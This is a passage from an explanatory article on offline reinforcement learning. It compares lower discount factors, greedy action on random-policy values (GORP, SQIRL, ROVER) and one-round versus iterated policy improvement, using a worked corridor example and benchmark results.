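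They tested this on tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Each log contained 50 runs from a mediocre policy and up to 100 fragments of runs from a random policy. One of their learners was TD3+BC, which is TD3 with a penalty for departing from the logged actions. The scores below are averages over three training runs, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

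| Task | Random fragments added | Score at γ = 0.99 | Score at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Hopper | 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker2d | 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

All the logs contain the same 50 useful runs, so the collapse on Hopper and Walker2d at a discount of 0.99 comes from how the learner used the random fragments. A discount of 0.95 prevented most of the damage. On clean data, it did not improve the Hopper score and lowered the Walker2d score by about ten points, as one would expect if short-sightedness makes the policy worse and there is little error to reduce. HalfCheetah scores barely changed with either the random fragments or the discount.

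Other algorithms responded differently. COMBO trains partly on runs generated by its own learned model. With the same change, its score rose from 26.1 to 65.5 on clean Walker2d data but fell from 32.6 to 27.6 on clean HalfCheetah data. Hu and colleagues attribute gains like the one on Walker2d to noise in the generated runs.

Hu and colleagues also show that a lower discount is itself a form of pessimism. Suppose that at each step, with probability ε, something other than the agent's action determines its next state, and the agent plans for the worst possible one. They prove that planning for this worst case with discount γ is equivalent to planning normally with discount (1−ε)γ, up to a constant that does not affect the choice of policy. Using a discount of 0.95 when the true one is 0.99 is therefore equivalent to planning for about a 4% chance per step of landing in the worst state.

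We can check this in the corridor, where landing in the worst state means ending up with nothing. An agent in the good corridor has a 96% chance of surviving each of the nine moves to R, so it gets there 69% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.69 · 2.74 = 1.89, which is exactly 3 · 0.95⁹.

To test this pessimism by itself, Hu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on expert data for a simulated robot hand, with an ensemble of value networks and no constraint keeping the policy near the data. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the score from 3.6 to 97.1 for twirling a pen and from 65.5 to 100.6 for hammering. A discount of 0.9 raised the score for opening a door from 2.2 to 106.4. On the fourth task, moving an object to a target, both agents failed, and the score only went from 0.4 to 0.5. The lower discount was not the only source of caution, because each agent had 50 value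 networks and Hu and colleagues list ensembles among the conservative methods. On standard benchmark data, a lower discount alone did not match the best offline algorithms of 2022.

Long mazes with a single reward at the goal should be the hardest case for a lower discount factor. Yet lowering it from 0.99 to 0.98, which halves the discount horizon from 100 steps to 50, raised the score on the largest maze from 37.8 to 45.7 and made almost no difference on the smallest.

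The guarantee for this kind of pessimism requires enough data, and the recommended discount approaches the evaluation discount as the log grows. A lower guidance discount can replace another form of pessimism, but the bound on the loss still contains 1/(1−γeval)², so the guarantee still weakens as the task's horizon grows.

### One discount for every state

A discount factor is a single number, while the quality of an offline dataset varies from state to state. Amit and colleagues show precisely what the number does to each estimate. For one-step backups that evaluate a fixed policy, training with a discount γ below γeval produces the same sequence of estimates as training with γeval after three changes. The rewards are multiplied by γeval/γ, the learning rate by γ/γeval, and the training objective gains a penalty

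λ · V(s)², with λ = (γeval−γ)/(2γ),

for each state s in the data, where V(s) is the estimated value of the state. A technique that discourages a learner from fitting noise is called a regulariser, and this one discourages large value estimates. With discounts of 0.95 and 0.99, λ is about 0.021. If a step gives no reward and leads to a state worth 1, the ordinary target is 0.99, and the penalty pulls the estimate down to 0.95.

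The penalty applies each time a state occurs in the data. Amit and colleagues point out that it is therefore weaker for rarely visited states and absent for states missing from the data. With a table of values, the data's influence on each entry shrinks in the same proportion, so every visited state gets the same percentage cut, whether the data contain one sample of it or ten thousand. L2 regularisation penalises the size of each table entry with the same strength however often the state is visited, so it has the most effect where data are scarce.

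In their tests on small grids, lowering the discount helped less as the data became less evenly spread over the states. L2 regularisation also became less effective, so the weighting of the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. Lowering the discount helped more when the starting state affected a run for longer, because a few short runs then represent the whole environment poorly. That test measured the accuracy of value estimates for a fixed policy. When choosing actions, lowering the discount also has a drawback in such environments, because short-sighted choices lose more reward there.

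Sarah Rathnam and colleagues express the objection about uneven data in terms of transition probabilities. According to the summary in *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), lowering the discount everywhere can act like an undesirable prior belief about the environment, whose strength differs between state-action pairs. For example, giving the disaster a 4% chance in the estimate for a pair with ten logged samples means adding about 0.4 invented samples of it, while for a pair with 1,000 samples it means adding about 42. The pairs with the most real data therefore get the most invented data, whereas a careful statistician would add more to the pairs with little real data.

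The truncated corridor log, with its invented value of 2 for going on at s4, is an extreme case of the same problem. At a discount factor of 0.95, waiting still looks worth 0.95⁴ · 2, or 1.63, so the agent walks into the bad corridor. It would exit only at a discount factor below 0.841. But an agent with such a low discount factor would also turn down the good corridor, even with a complete log and exact estimates, because waiting there is worthwhile only at 0.885 or above.

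Hu and colleagues listed a separate discount for each transition as future work. Two 2026 methods vary the discount, one offline and one online.

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to logs without rewards. A person compares ten pairs of recorded behaviour, and a network learns a reward function from the answers. With so few comparisons, the learned rewards are unreliable, and an agent can exploit the errors. The method therefore trains two value functions and lowers the discount to 0.7 for the 30% of transitions in each training batch where they disagree most. The other transitions keep a discount of 0.99. By the same worst-case reasoning, this amounts to planning for a 29% chance of disaster at the doubtful steps and none elsewhere.

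On seven robot-arm tasks, this schedule with randomly chosen comparisons scored 58 on average, against 46 for a baseline called Preference Transformer, and did better on six of the seven. The gains varied widely, with one task's score rising from 31.9 to 71.9 and another's from 82.0 to 83.3. Choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised the average to 83, so most of the full method's advantage comes from how it chooses them.

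The rule ranks transitions against each other, so it marks about 30% of them as doubtful however good the data are. If it marked three of the nine moves that lead to s9 and the final reward in the good corridor, waiting would be worth 0.97 and the agent would exit, but if it marked only two, waiting would be worth 1.37 and the agent would walk on. In the truncated log, marking only the step into s4 would leave waiting at 1.36, still high enough to mislead the agent, while marking all four steps would reduce it to 0.48. The outcome depends on whether the two value functions disagree in the right places, and the rule does not detect a mistake that both make.

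AdaGamma uses a small network to learn a discount between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. It trains the network so that the one-step target for a state matches the return over several logged steps, computed with a separate reference discount. Training the network to minimise the gap between each estimate and its backup target fails, because a lower discount makes the target depend less on other estimates and so makes the gap easier to close. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a network trained to minimise that gap gave nearly every state the same discount, about 0.911. With AdaGamma's method, the discounts averaged 0.971 and varied about fifteen times as much between states.

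Adding AdaGamma to soft actor-critic raised the average return on a simulated humanoid from 5,371, with a fixed discount of 0.99, to 6,908. On a four-legged robot the return rose from 3,101 to 4,130, though results there varied a lot between training runs. Fixing the discount at the average AdaGamma had learned did worse than letting it vary, which is evidence that the variation itself helps. In a four-week trial on about a million users of JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company, a coupon policy trained with AdaGamma increased orders more than one trained with standard soft actor-critic, at nearly the same overall rate of discounts to customers.

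All these agents except those in the coupon trial learned by trial and error in simulation, so these results do not show how well AdaGamma learns from a fixed log. Wang and colleagues prove that backups converge for any fixed assignment of discounts below 1 to states when the values are in a table, but they do not prove that the resulting policy is better under the evaluation discount. A badly chosen assignment could make the agent avoid a state merely because its discount is low.

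### Choosing the discount without trying the policy

Most of the successes above came from trying several discounts and comparing the scores of the resulting policies. Hu and colleagues used 0.95 for most tasks but 0.9 for some, including the door task. In OPRIDE, a discount of 0.7 scored 93.3 on a bin-picking task, against 72.1 for 0.5 and 70.9 for 0.95. Amit and colleagues recommend searching over discounts for each environment and amount of data. This search takes only computing time in a simulator, but a hospital needs offline learning because it cannot safely try out a dozen policies on patients.

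Jiang and colleagues propose choosing the discount by cross-validation, the standard method for such choices in supervised learning. The designer splits the logged steps at random into, say, three parts. The designer fits a training model to two of the parts, and the agent plans in it with each candidate discount. The designer then fits a validation model to the remaining part and uses it to estimate each resulting policy's value under the evaluation discount. After each part has been used once for validation, the designer picks the discount with the highest average value.

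They compared choosing the discount by cross-validation with fixed discounts of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 on 10,000 random tasks. Low fixed discounts did badly when there was plenty of data, and high ones did badly when there was little. Cross-validation came close to the best fixed discount at every data size, so in small tasks with random data a designer can choose the discount from the logged data alone.

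The procedure has a bias that ordinary cross-validation does not. A policy's value is a non-linear function of the transition probabilities, so errors that average to zero in the probabilities do not average to zero in the value. A small validation set also makes the environment look less random than it is, because a state-action pair sampled once appears to have only one possible outcome. Jiang and colleagues warn that a short-sighted policy may do well in such a model. With five runs of ten steps, a third of the log is about 17 steps, which cannot cover all 20 state-action pairs even once. The bias shrinks faster than the random error as data accumulate, but the choice of discount factor matters most when data are scarce.

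The measure used on the held-out data also matters. Wang and colleagues included a baseline that trained its discount network on the gap between estimates and backup targets in held-out data. The network settled on 0.9, the lowest discount allowed, in all three environments, and on the humanoid the baseline's return was 616, against 5,371 for a fixed discount of 0.99. The held-out data did not help because the gap is a poor measure of policy quality. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring policies on estimated return under the evaluation discount.

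Missing data are a harder problem. If a state-action pair never occurs in a dataset, Jiang and colleagues' procedure gives it a reward of 0.5 and an equal chance of leading to every state. The truncated corridor log has no steps beyond s4, so the training and validation models contain the same guess about those steps, however the designer splits the log. A policy that does well only because of that guess will pass validation at any discount.

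## Acting greedily on the values of a random policy

A lower guidance discount gives late rewards less weight, but the value estimates still assume that the agent will act as well as it can later on. A designer can instead estimate how much reward follows if the agent takes an action once and then acts at random for the rest of the run. The agent picks the action with the highest of these random-policy values. It doesn't need to act randomly itself, because the random policy is used only to compare actions.

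### Easy to estimate, sometimes badly short-sighted

If a random policy produced the log, its values can be estimated by Monte Carlo alone, averaging the returns that followed each action in each state. This needs no backups, so errors do not pass from one estimate to the next, and it takes no maximum, which would favor estimates that are too high. It weights every run equally, whereas importance sampling for a fixed plan discards nearly all of them. The policy being evaluated never changes, so a network that learns the values has a fixed target.

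In the earlier log of 10,000 random runs, only about ten reach the end of the corridor. With no discounting, the true value of waiting under random play is 3/512, or about 0.006, because the agent has to choose correctly nine times in a row. The average from the log is quite accurate, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. But it is far below the reward of 1 for exiting, so the agent exits and misses the reward of 3.

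This decision is short-sighted even though nothing is discounted. Random play halves the value of the late reward at each of the nine states, as a guidance discount of 0.5 would. An agent needs a discount of about 0.885 to choose correctly here.

The damage depends on how bad a wrong action is. Suppose that the wrong action at s1 to s9 left the agent where it was instead of ending the episode. A random policy would still get through the nine states, in about 18 actions. Under that policy, waiting would be worth 3 without discounting. With a discount of 0.99, it would be worth about 2.5, compared with 2.74 for an agent that walks straight to the end. Acting greedily on the random policy's values would then be optimal.

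### Adding rounds of value iteration

Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far a task is from this convenient case. They start from the random policy's Q-values, which they call Q¹, and apply one-step backups to every state:

Qᵏ⁺¹(s, a) = r + max Qᵏ(s′, a′).

Qᵏ(s, a) is then the value of taking action a in state s, making the best choices for the next k − 1 steps and acting at random after that. A task is k-QVI-solvable (QVI stands for Q-value iteration) if every policy that acts greedily on Qᵏ is optimal.

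In the good corridor, Qᵏ of waiting is 3/2¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k up to 10. This is 0.75 at k = 8 and 1.5 at k = 9, so the agent needs k = 9 before it prefers waiting to exiting. Discounting at 0.99 changes these values to 0.69 and 1.37, so the agent still needs k = 9. With a larger reward at the end, a smaller k is enough, such as k = 4 for R = 100. In the bad corridor, k = 1 is enough, because exiting is right and random play makes waiting look even worse than it is.

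The extra rounds bring back the chain of estimates that averaging avoided. At k = 9 the estimate for waiting depends on eight others, one fewer than in ordinary Q-learning. Random-policy values therefore help with the build-up of error only in tasks where a small k suffices.

### How often random-policy values are enough

To find out how common such tasks are, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic tasks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a set of generated video games called Procgen, and 33 grid puzzles. A program recorded every state, transition and reward in each task, in some cases tens of millions of states. With these tables they could calculate the random policy's values and the optimal policy exactly, without estimation error.

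They also trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that makes small changes to a policy, favouring actions that turned out better than expected. Each agent had 5 million steps to find an optimal policy.

| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting greedily on random-policy values is optimal | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| It is not optimal | 15 | 36 | 51 |
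| Total | 95 | 60 | 155 |

Acting greedily on the values of a random policy is optimal in two-thirds of the tasks, and in 84% of those that PPO solved. PPO solved 77% of the tasks where this greedy policy is optimal and 29% of the rest. In the other tasks that PPO solved, adding a few steps of lookahead to the random policy's values also worked. Nearly all the tasks are k-QVI-solvable for a very small k.

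A plausible explanation for the link with PPO is that an untrained policy network acts more or less at random, so PPO's first updates favour the actions that look good when later actions are random. If those actions are also optimal, training starts in the right direction.

The proportions may not carry over to longer tasks. The BRIDGE tasks last at most 200 steps, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues cut off some games early to keep the tables manageable, and a random policy has fewer chances to go wrong in a short run. A designer also cannot check the property in advance, because that requires knowing the optimal policy.

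### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which builds a policy one step at a time:

1. From the state that the actions chosen so far lead to, it lists every possible sequence of k actions.
2. It plays each sequence m times, continues each run at random to the end, and averages the returns.
3. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves on to the next step.

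For a task with T steps and A actions, GORP takes T² · Aᵏ · m steps of experience, which equals T² · A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A m with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. A task can therefore be hard because the agent must search deeply, or because random play gives such a weak signal that the agent needs many rollouts to judge the endpoints of the search.

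The good corridor has an effective horizon of 9, almost its full length of 10. With k = 9 and a single rollout per sequence, GORP tries waiting and walking to s9, then takes a random action. That action collects the reward of 3 half the time, the minimum the definition requires.

Two tasks from the paper show what makes the effective horizon long or short. In the sparse task, only one sequence of T actions earns a reward, which is 1. Random-policy values rank the right action first at every step, so k = 1, but GORP needs so many rollouts to identify it that H is about T. In the dense task, every correct action earns 1 until the agent makes a mistake. Under random play, a correct first action is worth between 1 and 2 and a wrong one is worth 0, so a few rollouts are enough and H is only about 1 + log_A T.

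The delayed task gives the same total reward as the dense one, but all of it at the end of the run. The random policy's values stay the same, and so does H, even though an agent that ignored rewards beyond a fixed window would need a window of T steps. Acting greedily on random-policy values can therefore work despite a long delay. It fails when the agent must make a long series of correct choices before getting any reward, especially if a small reward is available immediately.

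Real games tend to fall in between. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that H is at most 10.2. Their formula gives an upper bound of about 180 million steps for GORP, compared with a worst case of about 10²⁵ steps for a task of this size. PPO and deep Q-networks each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

Across BRIDGE, the number of steps predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed and 0.74 with the number deep Q-networks needed. The numbers for PPO and deep Q-networks had a correlation of 0.77 with each other. A formula based on a planning window, which ignores all rewards beyond the window, had correlations of 0.69 and 0.58, and its typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about 100,000, compared with 31 to 67 for the effective horizon. Using random play to evaluate what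 lies beyond the search was evidently much better than ignoring it.

GORP also did reasonably well on seven full-length Atari games, which are too large for exact tables. It beat both PPO and deep Q-networks on two games and one of these methods on another three. The tests used deterministic versions of the games, which matters because GORP learns a fixed list of actions.

GORP is an online method. At each step, it replays the actions it has already chosen and collects new random runs from there, so it has fresh data at every depth. In a fixed log of random runs, fewer runs match the chosen actions as the sequence gets longer.

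### Tasks with an element of chance

A fixed list of actions is of little use when the same action can lead to different states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* tests acting greedily on random-policy values in versions of the 155 tasks where the environment has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action. A task counts as solved if the policy's return is at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible return to the highest. Acting greedily on random-policy values solves more than half of the tasks, and many others need k between 2 and 5.

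The paper's algorithm, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), replaces GORP's averages with regression. For each step of the task, it collects runs that follow the policy learned so far and then act at random. It fits a neural network to the returns from the random part to estimate the random policy's values, then applies k − 1 backups to those estimates. The experiments used k of at most 5, so SQIRL never chained more than four backups, even in tasks with 200 steps.

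| Algorithm | Tasks solved, out of 155 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| Deep Q-networks | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL did as well as PPO and deep Q-networks in 85% of the tasks that both of them solved, and it never solved a task on which both had failed. On six full-length Atari games, it scored higher than both in three and lower than both in two. The comparison somewhat favors SQIRL, because the researchers tried five values of k for each task and searched for the best number of runs, but tuned the other algorithms only slightly. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning, not as a practical competitor.

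The paper also proves a bound on how much data SQIRL needs. It replaces the effective horizon with k + log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is the smallest difference in Qᵏ between the best action and the next best in any state. This version does not refer to GORP, so it applies to tasks with random outcomes. For estimates from broad classes of functions, including neural networks, the bound also contains a factor of 5ᵏ to allow for errors that grow through the backups. The factor is 5 at k = 1, about 3,000 at k = 5 and about 2 million at k = 9, the value the good corridor requires. Using few chained backups therefore keeps this factor small, but a task that needs a deep search loses that advantage.

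### Correct rankings that are too faint to measure

In the sparse task, the right action always has the highest value under the random policy, but only by a tiny amount. After a correct first action, the random policy has to guess the other T − 1 actions, so it succeeds with probability 1/A^(T−1). After a wrong first action it cannot succeed, so this probability is the gap between the value of the right action and that of any other. The gap is 1/512 with two actions and ten steps, about one in 537 million with two actions and thirty steps, and about one in 198 billion with 18 actions and ten steps.

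If exiting the good corridor gave no reward, random-policy values would rank waiting above exiting, 3/512 (about 0.006) to 0. But a log of 1,000 random runs has about a 38% chance of containing no run that reaches s10, in which case both estimates are 0 and the agent has no basis for a choice. However much data it has, a neural network whose estimates are off by 0.01 could still rank the two actions wrongly, because that error is larger than the gap between them.

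A backup that takes a maximum needs only one complete run to value waiting correctly. With averaging, each complete run raises the estimate by only 3 divided by the number of runs that waited. Averaging reduces the effect of any single value, which protects the agent from lucky or invented values but also dilutes real ones.

Chen and Paternain faced this problem when they used random play to create training data for a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. They wanted the network to act well in an unfamiliar environment after reading a record of what happened there. Training it requires knowing the best action in many states of many environments, which usually means solving each environment first. Their method instead picks a state, tries each action once, continues each run at random for up to N steps, and labels the state with the action that did best. It needs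 a simulator that can start a run from any state, so a log of past runs alone would not be enough.

They assume that the random policy and the optimal policy rank the same action first in every state. This holds in their test environments, which have a single goal. They point out that it can fail when there are two rewards in different places, depending on the size of the rewards and the discount. The good corridor is an example of this failure.

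Even where the assumption holds, Chen and Paternain's guarantee needs about 90 billion runs per action to be 95% sure of ranking the actions correctly in the bad corridor with a discount of 0.99. At s1, the hardest decision, about 770 runs that move on would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one reach the end. The guarantee covers any pattern of rewards up to a given size, and they acknowledge that it may be conservative.

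The choice of N was a compromise between the accuracy of the labels and the number of states they covered. In Darkroom, a 7-by-7 grid with a hidden goal and a limit of 49 moves, a small N gave accurate labels but only for states close to the goal, so the network learned nothing about the rest of the grid. With a larger N, random runs reached the goal from further away, but the labels were less accurate because luck influenced which run arrived soonest more than the first action did. N = 7 gave the best results. On average over five benchmarks, the trained networks came within 18.6% of networks trained on optimal labels when both acted from a fixed record of random behaviour.

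### Random-policy values for language models

In one class of problems that satisfies the ranking assumption exactly, a language model answers a mathematics question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and a program gives the finished answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and each text has only one possible predecessor, so the states form a tree.

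*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal for such problems. The value of a token is the probability of reaching a correct answer if every later token is chosen at random. This is positive if a correct answer is still reachable after that token, and zero otherwise. So whenever a correct answer is reachable, the greedy choice has a positive value and keeps one reachable. Repeating this at every step leads to a correct answer, which is optimal because all correct answers are worth the same.

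The good corridor is also deterministic and tree-shaped, with reward only at the end of a run. It breaks just one condition, because its reward has three possible values: 1 for exiting, 3 for walking to the end and 0 for leaving. A positive value means some reward is reachable but doesn't identify which one, and random play reaches the smaller reward far more often. He et al. extend the proof to rewards received during a run, but only if every continuation of a good action earns more than every continuation of a bad one. The corridor fails this condition too, because waiting and then leaving at s1 earns 0, less than the 1 for exiting.

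The theorem assumes exact values, and nobody could estimate these by random typing. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing one particular five-token answer at random is one in 10²⁵. The training method, called ROVER, therefore works differently:

- It samples several answers to each question from the current language model and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward.
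- It defines the value estimate of a token as the logarithm of its probability under the model being trained, minus the same logarithm for the model at the start of the training round. A setting called the temperature multiplies the difference, and its default is 1.
- For each token in an answer, the training target is the answer's adjusted reward plus the average value estimate over the whole vocabulary at the next position. Training reduces the squared difference between estimate and target.

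The average over the vocabulary matches the backup for a random policy, but the rest of the method departs from the theorem. The answers come from a trained language model instead of a random policy, every token receives the reward instead of only the last one, and the reference model changes each round. He et al. show that, for small updates, the training step is close to that of GRPO, a relative of PPO that is common in language-model training. The main difference is the extra average over the vocabulary.

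That average is positive when the model spreads its probabilities over the vocabulary more evenly than it did at the start of the round. It therefore rewards tokens that lead to positions where the model still spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. This fits an experiment by He and colleagues. When they removed the term, the model's outputs became shorter and less varied, and it solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts. Scaling the term to a fifth of its normal size made little difference, while multiplying it by five made the results worse.

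They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and one set of science questions. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. DAPO and REINFORCE++, like GRPO, are variants of the standard approach.

| Training method | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 28.8 |
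| GRPO | 35.3 | 39.7 |
| DAPO | 34.8 | 41.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 33.5 | 40.6 |
| ROVER | 36.5 | 48.4 |

ROVER beat the best alternative by 1.2 points on the smaller model and 7.3 on the larger. The gap was wider when the larger model had 256 attempts at each problem, with ROVER solving 72.0% on average across three sets of competition problems and the best alternative solving 55.2%. ROVER's answers were also more varied. In one example, a puzzle about making a target number from a few given numbers, the ROVER model found 17 different solutions and the GRPO model found three. On question answering with a search tool, ROVER scored 0.360 on average and GRPO scored 0.342.

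These results are good evidence for the training recipe, but weaker evidence that random-policy values are enough. The method keeps sampling from its policy as that policy improves, so it still relies on the repeated improvement that the theorem would make unnecessary. In an earlier preprint, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the practical version uses approximations, and that the conditions of the proof may not hold when a model uses tools or receives feedback partway through. They also ran the comparisons themselves, on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

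## One round of policy improvement or many

Acting greedily on a random policy's values is one round of policy improvement from a poor starting point. Most logs come from better policies, such as those of physicians, plant operators or half-trained agents. A designer can estimate the values of the policy that produced the data, act greedily on them and stop, or can go on to estimate the values of the improved policy, improve on that, and repeat.

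The data support the first value estimate directly, because the log records what the behaviour policy did after each action and the rewards that followed. Every later round has to estimate the values of a policy that did not generate the log. As that policy moves away from the behaviour policy, fewer logged steps match its choices.

If the logged policy continues with the same probability p at each state from s1 to s9 of the good corridor, the undiscounted value of waiting under that policy is 3p⁹, because reaching R after waiting takes nine such choices. This exceeds the 1 for exiting only if p is above about 0.885. At p = 0.9 the estimated value of waiting is 1.16, so the agent waits. At p = 0.8 it is only 0.40, so the agent exits and misses the reward of 3. The threshold is the same as for the guidance discount, because a chance of leaving at each state reduces the value of a late reward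 in the same way as discounting.

A second round corrects the mistake. At s1 to s9, going on has a positive value under the behaviour policy and leaving is worth 0, so the policy from the first round goes on at those states, even though it exits at s0. Evaluating that policy in the second round gives waiting a value of 3, so the agent waits. Two rounds are enough for any p above zero if the estimates are exact.

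In other problems, policy iteration might need many more rounds. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, cite an upper limit on the number of rounds that grows with the number of states times the number of actions times the discount horizon. That product is 2,200 for the corridor with a discount of 0.99. They add that policy iteration usually converges much sooner, and describe stopping after one round as a form of early stopping, which means ending training before a model fits the noise in its data.

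More rounds can also do harm. In the truncated corridor log, every run left at s4 or earlier, so no data supports the network's estimate of 2 for going on at s4. The behaviour policy always left at s4, so waiting is worth 0 under that policy and the agent exits after one round. But the improved policy would go on at s4, since 2 is more than 0. Later rounds evaluate this choice and carry the 2 back towards s0. By the fifth round at the latest, the agent waits, and in the bad corridor it gets 0.5 instead of 1.

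### The experiments that made the case for one round

In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) showed that one round of policy improvement could compete with far more complicated methods. They trained one network to imitate the behaviour policy and another to estimate its values, using backups that take the next action from the log. They then trained a new policy once on those values, keeping it close to the data. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) had already tried a single greedy step on tasks with a fixed list of actions, such as Atari games, and noted that one step cannot guarantee optimal behaviour in general.

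Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared three versions of the one-round method with the best published scores of iterated algorithms on 16 D4RL datasets. The best one-round version won on ten, tied on one and lost on five. On data from a partly trained Walker2d agent's replay memory, it scored 71.6, while the best iterated score was 26.7. It lost on all three random datasets, by the most on HalfCheetah, where it scored 6.9 and the best iterated score was 35.4.

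This comparison unfairly favored the one-round method. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* that some of the published scores came from an older version of the benchmark, on which scores are generally lower. When all methods were scored on the newer version, the totals over nine locomotion datasets were 684.6 for one round, 692.4 for implicit Q-learning and 698.5 for conservative Q-learning. One round did about as well as the other two methods on these tasks, but no better.

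Brandfonbrener and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison of three schedules, using the same code and the same penalty for departing from the data. The first schedule did one round of policy improvement, and the second did five full rounds. The third alternated between small updates to the values and the policy, as most offline algorithms do, and repeated this 100,000 times. The table shows average scores over three simulated robots.

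| Source of the data | One round | Five rounds | Continual small updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Mediocre policy and expert | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random policy | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

One round of policy improvement was clearly better on data from a mediocre policy. More rounds were better on random data, though all the scores were low. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and mediocre HalfCheetah runs, a small share of mediocre runs was enough for one round to overtake continual updates. One round was also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty, continual updates often began to learn and then collapsed. The researchers tuned the settings of all these methods by trying policies in the simulator.

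### How later rounds reuse the same errors

Part of the trouble with many rounds is distribution shift. Brandfonbrener and colleagues identify a separate cause, which they call iterative error exploitation. An algorithm that works from one log uses the same data in every round, and usually starts each estimate from the previous one, so its errors stay much the same. If they are exactly the same, the estimate for a policy π is

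estimated Q(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) + the expected discounted sum of ε(sₜ, aₜ),

where ε(s, a) is the error that the data cause at each state-action pair. The errors act like an extra reward that exists only in the estimates. Each round improves the policy on the sum of real and false rewards, so the policy drifts towards places where the false ones are large. These are usually places with little data. The behaviour policy's own values contain little of this false reward because the policy mostly visits well-covered states.

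They illustrate this on a 15-by-15 grid. One corner gives a reward of 1, and the states along two walls give noisy rewards that average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a wall state's average logged reward is positive is 31% with one logged reward and about 0.6% with 25. In a log from a policy that takes the best action a fifth of the time and otherwise moves at random, some wall states look good by luck. With this log, one round of policy improvement gave the best policy, and later rounds spread the overestimated values across the grid.

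The result reversed when the logged policy headed towards the walls a fifth of the time instead, and several rounds did much better than one. The log contained more rewards from the noisy states, which made the errors smaller. It also contained fewer visits to the good corner, so the behaviour policy's values barely reflected the reward there.

To separate the effects of data reuse and distribution shift, Brandfonbrener and colleagues re-estimated the values of policies from various points in HalfCheetah training, using new data. The new estimates also became less accurate as the policies moved away from the logged behaviour, but they lacked the upward bias of the original estimates. An offline learner cannot collect new data to remove this bias.

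### Stitching

A log may contain every part of a good plan even if no single run contains the whole plan. Joining the good parts of different runs is called stitching. Suppose 300 runs in the good corridor start at s0, wait, walk to s5 and leave. Another 100 runs start at s5 and walk to the end. No run that waits at s0 gets any reward, so averaging complete returns gives waiting a value of 0.

Backups do better, because they use what happened at s5 in both groups of runs. But only a quarter of the logged actions at s5 go on, so under the behaviour policy both s5 and waiting are worth 0.75, and the agent still exits after one round. The second round evaluates a policy that goes on at s5, which makes waiting worth 3. One round would have been enough if at least a third of the logged actions at s5 had gone on, but each further join where good actions are rare lowers the first-round value of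 waiting again. With two joins at which a quarter of the actions are good, that value would be only 0.19.

Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect in a U-shaped maze with a reward of 10 at the goal. The log held one optimal run and 99 random ones, and a quarter of moves sent the agent to a random state. The behaviour policy's values were almost zero far from the goal, so noise determined which action looked best. Implicit Q-learning, with its parameter τ set to 0.95, recovered values close to the optimal ones. Setting τ to 0.5 gives the behaviour policy's values, so raising it from there moves the method from one round of improvement towards many.

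They then tested AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. In the medium and large mazes, few or no logged runs come close to the best route.

| Summed score | One round | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six AntMaze datasets | 125.3 | 303.6 | 378.0 |
| Four medium and large mazes only | 0.3 | 145.6 | 228.3 |

One round of policy improvement did reasonably well in the small mazes and failed almost completely in the others. This weakness could not show up in the locomotion datasets, because many of their runs are already close to optimal.

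Neural networks can also join runs that never pass through the same state, if they give similar values to similar states. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested this on a grid where an agent carries boxes to targets. In one test, agents that had only moved two of three boxes had to move all three. Most methods that learned from complete returns did nearly as well as methods with backups, and larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both. Methods with backups did better when an agent had to combine two familiar journeys into a diagonal one, but even there success fell from nearly perfect with one box to zero with four.

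These results weaken the case that stitching requires backups. They provide little evidence about whether it requires several rounds of policy improvement, because the agents kept improving their policies while collecting 500 million steps of new experience.

### A 2026 study with a different meaning of "step"

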